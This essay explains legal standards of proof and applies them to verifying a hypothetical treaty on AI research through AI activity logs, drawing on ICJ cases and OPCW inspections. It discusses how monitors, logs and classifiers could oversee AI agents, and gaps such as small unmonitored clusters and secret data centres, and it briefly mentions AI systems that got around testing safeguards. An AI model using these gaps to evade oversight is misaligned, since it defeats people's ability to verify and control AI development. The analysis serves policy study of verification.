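# Standards of proof in arms control compliance disputes, and what they would ask of AI activity logs

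## Compliance disputes and AI activity logs: the background

An arms control compliance dispute begins when one party to an agreement accuses another of breaking it. Usually the accuser has a guilty explanation for the evidence, such as a building, a purchase or a chemical trace, and the accused state has an innocent one. Some body then has to decide whether the accused state broke the agreement, or say that it cannot tell. Governments act on the answer by imposing sanctions, taking the case to the United Nations Security Council or carrying on as before.

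Evidence, findings and verdicts are distinct. Suppose that inspectors swab a pump at a factory that makes flame retardants, and a laboratory detects methylphosphonic acid on the swab. The acid is ambiguous evidence, because both the nerve agent sarin and certain flame retardants leave it behind when they break down. The inspectors then review the purchase records, interview the staff and conclude that somebody made sarin at the factory that spring. This factual conclusion is a finding. It doesn't settle whether the state broke the treaty, since the treaty may permit small declared quantities for research on protective equipment. A verdict is a formal statement by an authorized body that a state has or has not broken its obligations. The standard of proof is how sure that body must be before it states that something happened.

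Finding and verdict often come from different people, and three existing systems divide the work in different ways.

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) establish the facts. The member states judge compliance through an elected Executive Council and a conference of all parties.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, and the Director General reports their findings. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors decides whether a state is in non-compliance.

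American officials establish the facts for the US State Department's annual compliance report, relying heavily on intelligence, and no international body is involved. The US government then judges compliance itself, and its judgment binds nobody else.

### What an AI activity log records

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs code, calls other programs and sometimes starts further agents to share the work. A tool call is a request from an agent to another program, such as a search engine. An AI activity log is a record of the jobs, instructions, tool calls and code runs of AI agents in a data centre.

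Companies already keep such logs for reasons unrelated to treaties. When something goes wrong, they want to know which agent did it and on whose authority. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to record an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, its outputs, and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Their report on AI agents accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. Some regulators ask for some of these records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, and a Chinese standards committee, in its safety framework, tells operators of large models to keep logs of system and user activity.

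The four entries below are invented. They come from an imaginary company that sells a customer-service chatbot.

| Time (UTC) | Agent | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | 3071, authorised by employee K-18 | Job | "Cut the running cost of the customer-service model." Eight chips reserved. |
| 02:14:55 | 3071, to agent 3072 | Instruction | "Check whether a smaller model can match the current one. Try other training methods if needed." |
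| 02:16:31 | 3072 | Tool call | Search of company code for the optimizer, the routine that adjusts a model during training. Three files read. |
| 02:58:12 | 3072 | Code run | Small model trained for 41 minutes on eight chips with an altered optimizer. Same score as before, with 30% less computation. |

Like the swab from the pump, these log lines are evidence that fits two explanations, even though nothing in them is hidden. The company may have been making a chatbot cheaper, as the job description states, or it may have been using the chatbot as a pretext to test a better way to train AI models in general.

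An AI activity log differs from the swab in that the accused party's own machines write it. In a system with many agents, according to Bengio and colleagues, whoever runs the software that hands out the work has to keep the records coherent. In a treaty dispute, that would normally be the company or state under suspicion. Cryptographic signatures can reveal later changes to a log, but that solves only part of the problem. Logs may also contain users' inputs and sensitive details of the tools, which makes them worth stealing, and a government would hesitate to show a rival the full logs of its leading AI companies.

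### The draft agreement

Inspectors would have a use for these records only if an agreement restricted what the agents may do. The most detailed text of such an agreement is the model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to human extinction. The paper, published in November 2025, gives the full text of fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents for each. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist.

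The draft agreement forbids its parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count, mainly the computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² FLOP and the applicable ban may go ahead only if inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the site, approve it in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

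These limits are low. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the 10²⁴ limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

A second limit requires any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring therefore could not do much large-scale training on it.

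Limits on computation would become less effective, however, if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need permission to train it. The draft therefore restricts research as well. By MIRI's account, Article VIII covers work on more capable general-purpose systems, much more efficient ways of training them, better AI chips, and methods for spreading training across many sites, which would make monitoring harder. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stay legal.

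Under the draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work, and an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

The hypothetical company's code run shows why research is the difficult part to police. Eight H100s running at full capacity for 41 minutes perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the level at which the draft requires approval for a training run. No rule about training scale would cover the company's run. If it broke the agreement, it did so as research, because of what the agents were trying to find out, which a meter on the chips does not measure.

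### Why the logs might be the main trace

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher returns to this problem and uses the draft agreement as a framework to examine how governments could check that nobody is doing the forbidden research. Scher leaves open exactly which research would be forbidden.

If people did the research, the problem would be manageable, at least within known organisations. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the tens of thousands at most, and inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and watch for sudden changes of employer. But Scher expects that by the time an agreement enters into force, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. An AI agent has no colleagues who might report a violation, and it keeps no personal notes. One employee could write a line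 of instructions in the evening and find several hundred experiments finished the next morning. Interviewing that employee would reveal only the instructions, while evidence of the experiments would survive mainly in the machines' records, which is why inspectors would want the logs.

Scher thinks the shift has both drawbacks and advantages for monitoring. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

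The paper catalogues 28 mechanisms. Eight, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and sting operations, are for uncovering secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, five apply to the use of monitored chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Record-keeping is among the twelve for declared organisations, which would have to keep auditable records, such as meeting notes, code changes and the workloads on their chips, and hand over a selection on request. Scher suggests a regime might instead require a cryptographically signed ledger of the organisation's code, kept for later audit.

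An AI activity log would record more than a ledger of code, because it would also include the instructions and tool calls. In that respect it is similar to another entry in the catalogue, in which automated classifiers read all inputs and outputs of the models on monitored chips and flag anything that looks like forbidden research. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for. It would be harder to convince outside inspectors that the screening covers everything.

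Scher ranks record-keeping tenth in priority of the twelve mechanisms in its group, and automated review of an organisation's code first, by an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Record-keeping is easier to introduce than resident auditors, and organisations would probably object to it less, but it gives weaker evidence. The ranking seems fair for records that a company selects and hands over when asked. A complete log that inspectors could search for themselves might deserve a higher place, though it would also be much more intrusive.

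Even a perfect log covers only the machines that keep one. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and useful research can take very little hardware. The paper cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored. The risk is limited somewhat because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the people running a secret project would eventually want to test their results on a big cluster, which inspectors would know about.

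### Where matters stand in December 2026

No agreement restricting AI research is in force, and no government has published a proposal as strict as MIRI's draft, but governments have begun to discuss related questions with some urgency. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which a group of leaders pointed to capable AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission support the call, and that they want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Three days later, a group of civil society organisations addressed research more directly. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), on the AI Safety Connect site, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement,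 meaning AI systems that improve AI systems.

The British government has the most definite plan. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham warned that AI development may soon involve little or no human work, and named four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI does good. The guardrails would not ban any kind of research or create a body to rule on whether a state had broken the compact. Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business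 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Krasodomski (2026), in the Chatham House comment *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort needs the support of the United States and China. Those two countries have made modest agreements. After a summit in Washington in September, they undertook to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither report mentions any means of verification. Bessent also spoke of the need for American laboratories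 to keep their lead over China, which is hard to reconcile with a joint halt to research.

Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December, and the UK's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before then.

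## What a standard of proof is

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty a body needs before it states that something happened. The choice of standard can decide a dispute by itself. In the flame retardant factory example, the swab, purchase records and interviews might make it 70% likely that somebody produced sarin there. On that evidence, a body that requires only a better-than-even chance would state that it happened, but one that requires near certainty would not.

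The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. It usually lies with the party making the claim, so an accuser who falls short of the standard loses, and the accused doesn't have to prove its innocence. Lawyers often use "burden of proof" to mean the standard of proof as well. Green (2009), in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, distinguishes how much evidence a claim needs from which party has to supply it.

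An accused state can still come under pressure to explain itself. When The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide before the International Court of Justice, Myanmar complained that The Gambia had misunderstood the burden of proof and expected Myanmar to offer innocent explanations. A contributor to the law forum Just Security replied that Myanmar had no legal duty to disprove anything, only a tactical choice between explaining why the evidence did not show genocidal intent and accepting a higher risk that the Court would find that it did.

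### The usual levels

Lawyers commonly distinguish about five levels of proof, listed in the table from lowest to highest. The last column gives the average probability that judges in a survey attached to each level, or to its closest American equivalent.

| Standard | What the decider must think | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | There is a concrete reason to think it may have happened | Stopping somebody in the street; opening an inquiry | 42% |
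| Reasonable grounds | A careful person could conclude from this evidence that it happened | Arrests; international fact-finding | 50% (for "probable cause") |
| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Civil lawsuits | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is highly probable | Some serious civil cases in the United States | 73% |
| Conclusive proof | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal convictions; the gravest charges between states | 90% (for "beyond reasonable doubt") |

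The figures come from *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a *Judicature* article on a survey of 124 judges conducted between 2007 and 2012. The judges largely agreed about the balance of probabilities, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. For suspicion, the average was 42% but the standard deviation was more than 22 points, so the judges disagreed widely about what the word requires.

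Most international fact-finding bodies, including the OPCW's chemical attack investigators, use the "reasonable grounds" standard. Clear and convincing evidence is mainly an American standard. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Burden of Proof*, American states must meet it before they commit somebody to a psychiatric hospital or end a parent's legal rights over a child. Illinois jury instructions, reproduced by the Illinois State Bar Association (2007), define clear and convincing evidence as proof that produces "the firm and abiding belief that it is highly probable" that the claim is true. Illinois courts forbid judges and lawyers to define "beyond a reasonable doubt" for a jury.

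Researchers have been putting numbers on these phrases for decades. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, also surveyed judges, and their average for "beyond a reasonable doubt" was again about 90%. McCauliff concluded that American courts had invented too many standards, which confused the people who had to apply them. When Rita Simon and Linda Mahan (1971) surveyed judges, about a third put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 100%, which no real evidence could reach. Such figures have occasionally affected a case. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a juvenile's robbery case that rested on eyewitness testimony alone, with a certainty of "seven or eight" out of ten. The District of Columbia's appeal court reversed the guilty finding by two votes to one, partly because the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey had put the standard above 70 or 80%.

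### How the International Court of Justice has varied its standard

The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states. Its statute sets no standard of proof, so its judges have worked one out case by case, requiring stronger proof for more serious charges.

The earliest case concerned two British destroyers that struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Šibenik, and that the ships had left a few days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent two experts to Šibenik to check. It decided that what Kovacic had seen did not prove that the ships laid the mines off Albania, and that what he had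 heard from others remained allegation. The judges held that so grave a charge called for "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it. Because Albania alone controlled the coast, the judges let Britain prove this by inference, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". They held Albania responsible on this second argument.

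The Court was less explicit in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018), in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, recount how American warships attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988. The United States claimed self-defence because a missile had hit a tanker under its flag and a mine had damaged one of its frigates, so it had to prove that Iran was responsible for both. Other mines near the frigate had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, and the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". According to the summary on the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* page, the United States "had not succeeded in showing" that the conditions for self-defence existed.

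The judges did not explain how much evidence would have been enough. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who voted with the majority, objected to this in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2003). In her view, the only general agreement was that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be in the evidence". Green finds that a standard of proof for self-defence seemed to be emerging from *Oil Platforms* and an earlier case about Nicaragua, but that a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo left it unclear again.

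In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice (2007) finally named a standard. Bosnia and Herzegovina had accused Serbia of committing genocide and of failing to prevent and punish it. For charges of exceptional gravity, such as committing genocide, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence and said it must be "fully convinced" that the allegations had been "clearly established". For the failure to prevent and punish, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it.

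In the 2007 judgment, the Court also accepted as "highly persuasive" the facts that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had found at trial, unless the tribunal's appeal judges had overturned them. It said the value of an official report depended on, among other things, who wrote it, how they gathered their information, and whether the other side disputed the facts in it.

The most recent ruling on the matter is the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, of 19 November 2026. The judges held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. The Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026). Six months before the ruling, *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) had described the Court's approach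 to evidence as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

The Court did not change the wording of the standard. Milanovic (2026), in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, finds that it kept its high standard and its strict test for circumstantial evidence, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that it need not be the only intent, because an army can mean both to expel a people and to destroy it. According to the unofficial guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the facts. The Gambia also alleged that Myanmar had imposed measures to prevent births, but the Court did not consider this conclusively proved.

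The judges also had to weigh findings made at a lower standard, including those of a UN fact-finding mission that had used the standard of reasonable grounds. According to the second part of Milanovic's article, the judges thought this called for some caution, though they found the mission's methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to a second UN body, which had collected its evidence to the standard of a criminal trial. A finding on reasonable grounds can therefore help to prove a more serious charge, but someone has to test it again first.

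Scholars disagree about how many standards the Court has. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that the Court's many phrases may be variants of three standards: prima facie evidence (which is enough unless rebutted), the balance of probabilities, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Milanovic regards "fully conclusive" as practically the same as "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase he thinks the Court avoided because of its association with criminal trials. He also sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority kept the old formula while weighing the evidence more flexibly. If he is right, naming a standard in a treaty would still leave future judges a good deal of freedom in applying it.

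### Where to set the threshold

One reason a graver charge should need more proof comes from comparing the harm done by the two possible mistakes. Let C1 be the harm from a wrong accusation, C2 the harm from a missed breach, and p the probability that the state broke its obligations. Assume that a correct decision does no harm.

Accusing the state has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C2.

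Accusing is cheaper when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrong accusation and a missed breach are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the balance of probabilities. It rises to 0.8 if a wrong accusation is four times as bad as a missed breach, and falls to 0.1 if a missed breach is nine times as bad as a wrong accusation.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. Dhami and colleagues, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, cite several writers who reach about 90% for criminal convictions in this way, close to the average answer in the surveys of judges.

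The formula also explains why one dispute may go through several standards of proof. Inspecting an innocent factory wastes some money and embarrasses its owners. If a needless inspection does a ninth as much harm as a missed breach, a 10% chance of a breach justifies the inspection. A 10% chance would be a very poor basis for sanctions, because they can do great damage to an innocent country.

People who agree about the evidence can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about how harmful a missed breach is compared with a false accusation. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the model treaty on superintelligence, think that a missed breach could end in human extinction. Somebody who shares that view might put C2 at 99 times C1, which would lower the threshold to 1%. A government that mainly fears losing its AI industry to false accusations might want 90%. If both put the probability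 of a breach at 40%, the first would find a breach and the second would not. The 1% threshold also has a practical problem, because accusations made on a 1% chance would nearly always be wrong and governments would soon stop acting on them.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, adds that the threshold also affects behaviour beforehand, which a simple comparison of mistakes leaves out. A lower threshold deters more violations, but it also discourages harmless activity that might look like a violation. Under an agreement on AI research, a company might give up making its chatbot cheaper because that work resembles forbidden research. One can count such losses as part of C1, though they would be hard to measure.

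### How evidence moves the odds

A threshold is useful only if the decider can judge p. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the state broke the rules divided by the chance of seeing it if the state did not. The odds of a violation after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

The swab from the factory pump can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose that methylphosphonic acid turns up at 90% of sites where somebody has made sarin and at 30% of innocent flame retardant factories. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. If inspectors had put the chance of sarin production at 10% beforehand, their prior odds were 1 to 9. The swab raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Suppose they then find purchase records that are 15 times as likely at a factory that made sarin as at an innocent one,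 even given the swab result. The odds become 45 to 9, or 5 to 1, and the probability is 83%, which meets a threshold of 80% but not one of 90%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point. An observer who trusts the accused state and begins at 1% would arrive at 31% after the same swab and the same records. With a threshold of 0.8, the inspectors who began at 10% need evidence with a combined ratio of 36, while the trusting observer needs 396. Martin and Schum (1987), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, proposed measuring a burden of proof by how strong the evidence must be to move somebody's prior opinion to the threshold. Their study used only 15 undergraduates, so the proposal matters more than the data. The difficulty is acute in arms control because rival governments rarely begin with the same opinion of each other.

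A detection probability is easy to mistake for the probability of a breach. It is the chance that an inspection system will raise an alarm if there is a breach. It is the numerator of a likelihood ratio and leaves out false alarms. Suppose a system catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites, and 2% of sites are in breach. Among 10,000 sites, it would raise alarms at 180 of the 200 in breach and at 490 of the 9,800 innocent ones. The chance that a site with an alarm is in breach would therefore be 180 out of 670, or 27%.

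An intelligence agency's stated confidence is different from a standard of proof. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence issued rules that separate likelihood from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, while high, moderate or low confidence describes how good the sources and reasoning are. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. Even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. In October 2002 American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. After the invasion, American investigators searched the country and found no militarily significant stockpiles.

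### The puzzle of statistical evidence

Many lawyers don't accept that evidence is sufficient just because it raises p above a threshold. An example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), with the numbers slightly changed, shows why. Of 1,000 people watching a rodeo, 100 bought tickets and the rest climbed over the fence. The organiser picks one spectator at random and sues for the price of a ticket. With no other evidence, there is a 90% chance that this person is a gatecrasher, well above the balance of probabilities. Yet many lawyers would refuse to find against the spectator, because the organiser could otherwise sue all 1,000 in turn and win every case, including the 100 against people who had paid.

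An American court faced a version of this problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A Massachusetts driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The court ruled that mathematical chances in her favour were not enough to prove her case. Laurence Tribe's article *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) popularised a similar problem, in which a blue bus injures somebody and one company runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town.

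The headcount at the rodeo gives prior odds of 9 to 1, and there is no further evidence to update them. The count would be the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid. Judith Jarvis Thomson used a similar idea in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), arguing that the evidence should have a suitable causal connection to the particular act, as when a witness remembers a man climbing the fence because he climbed it. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a more practical reason not to rely on headcounts. If courts rely on them, a spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket, since the verdict will be the same either way. This reason also applies to treaties, because a state that expects condemnation whatever it does has little incentive to comply.

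Defenders of statistical evidence, such as Frederick Schauer in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes an eyewitness because people in similar conditions usually get such things right, which is also a generalisation about a group. Refusing to rely on statistics also leads to errors. Across the 1,000 spectators, a court that always refused would be wrong 900 times, compared with 100 times for a court that always found against them.

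People's reluctance to find liability on statistics alone doesn't seem to come from misjudging the odds. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), Gary Wells gave participants versions of the bus case. They put the probability that the company's bus was responsible at about 80%, whether the evidence was the company's share of the traffic or the record of a witness who was right 80% of the time. But they were far less willing to hold the company liable on the traffic figures.

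Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* offers a solution by separating the weight of the evidence, meaning how complete it is, from how strongly it favours one side. An organiser who could have kept ticket stubs but didn't might deserve to lose for that reason, whatever share of the crowd got in without paying.

The International Court of Justice faced a similar argument in the Corfu Channel case. Britain argued that Yugoslavia was Albania's close ally and the only neighbouring state with mines of the German type at issue. The Court doubted that Britain had proved Yugoslavia had such mines, and held that these facts, even if proved, led to "no firm conclusion". The Soviet judge, Krylov, thought the Court should have been equally strict about Albania's knowledge of the mines. "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities," he wrote in a dissent that the commentary *Corfu Channel Case*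 quotes. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every verdict, since some doubt always remains.

A base rate can still justify action short of a verdict. If nine out of ten factories that bought a certain pair of chemicals had been making weapons, inspectors would have ample reason to visit the next buyer. They could then collect evidence about that particular factory, which the rodeo organiser never did about the spectator.

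## Finding facts and giving verdicts under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an unusually strong way to investigate suspected violations. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. When the members condemned Syria in 2021, they relied on the findings of investigators whom Syria had refused to admit.

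### A challenge inspection, step by step

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, encourages members to talk before demanding an inspection, but doesn't require them to. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, which the other must supply within 10 days. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the practical details of inspections.

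The accuser sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must specify the state to be inspected, the point where inspectors will enter the country, the size and type of the site, and the accuser's proposed observer. It must also identify the treaty provisions at issue, describe the suspected breach and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The accuser marks the site on a diagram, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible, and draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building.

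The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The treaty sets no minimum strength for the accuser's evidence, so in effect a suspicion is enough for the inspection to go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

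The Director-General must warn the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may be on the team. The table gives the deadlines that Part X sets for a site the accused state has never declared to the OPCW.

| Hours after the team enters the country | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The state has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
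| 24 | It has accepted the accuser's perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | It has taken the inspectors to the site |
| 108 | It has let them inside |
| 192 | The inspectors have finished, unless the state agrees to an extension |

Most of the delay comes from settling the perimeter. If the state and the inspectors cannot agree on it, they may keep negotiating at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the state's version prevails. At an undeclared site, a state that uses all the time allowed has five days between the warning and the first inspector's entry. At most declared facilities, the state must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and may hold them up with briefings for no more than three hours.

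Five days is long enough to scrub a laboratory. While they wait, the inspectors can limit the loss of evidence by working in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter, where they may take samples of air, soil and waste water. They may also photograph every exit and look inside departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private passenger cars, so someone could still carry out a notebook or a small flask unnoticed.

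Once the inspectors are inside, the rules on managed access let the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as the design of a missile or a commercial process. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, or ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random and see only those. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The state may also insist that chemists test samples only for the chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. Using chlorine to harm people breaks the treaty, but chlorine is not on those lists, so an inspection on these terms could miss a chlorine weapon.

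The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their offices. Within 20 days of the inspection, the accused state receives a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential material. The final report, due within 30 days of the inspection, contains the inspectors' factual findings and their assessment of the access and cooperation they received. The Director-General sends it to every member state and passes on the comments of the accusing and accused states.

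The Executive Council gives the verdict. It must consider whether non-compliance occurred, whether the request fell within the scope of the treaty, and whether the accuser abused its right to make the request. An accuser that did may have to pay part of the cost. If the Council finds a breach, it can take measures itself and recommend others to the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members.

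Neither Article IX nor Part X states how sure the Council must be before it finds a breach. The closest wording limits inspectors to the methods necessary to provide "sufficient relevant facts to clarify the concern". That doesn't help a government decide whether to vote for a finding of non-compliance when it thinks a breach is 60% likely, or only when it thinks one is 95% likely. Presumably each government on the Council would apply its own threshold. The treaty is also vague about the burden of proof. The accused state has "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but the treaty doesn't specify what happens if those efforts convince nobody.

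### Why nobody has asked for one

Diplomats and arms control analysts have offered several explanations for why the procedure has gone unused for 29 years. An accusing government has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an informant or reveal what its satellites can see. It risks a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own sites. It also can't be certain that inspectors will be let in. The 1998 American law that implements the treaty lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and other governments could claim the same exception.

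The greatest worry is probably that the inspectors would find nothing. As an invented example, suppose a government is 70% sure that a plant makes nerve agent, and that inspectors arriving after five days' notice would find proof at 60% of guilty plants. A clean report would be certain at an innocent plant and 40% likely at a guilty one, so it should lower the government's estimate only to about 48%. But the accused state could announce that the OPCW had cleared it.

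The American dispute with Iran fits this explanation. Since the treaty's early years, American officials have accused Iran of hiding part of a chemical weapons programme. In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, told the other members that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs. Iran denied it. The United States has never asked for a challenge inspection there, so the OPCW has never had to decide who was right.

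Members have been more willing to use the milder procedure of asking for an explanation. In October 2021, 45 of them sent Russia written questions about the nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own.

### The investigations in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, during its civil war, under Western pressure over poison gas attacks on the opposition (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Security Council resolution 2118 obliged Syria to give OPCW staff immediate and unfettered access to any site or person they thought important, without 108 hours of negotiation. On paper, these powers were stronger than those of a challenge inspection, which would therefore have added little to Syria's duties.

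After reports of chlorine attacks in 2014, the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to examine them. It could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but it had no authority to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the OPCW and the United Nations, to identify those responsible. The Mechanism held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also attributed two mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State group.

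Russia, Syria's ally, objected to the Mechanism's methods, including its failure to visit Khan Shaykhun, and vetoed its renewal in October and November 2017, after which the Mechanism closed. No member has a veto in the OPCW's Conference, and in June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify those responsible. The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work a year later.

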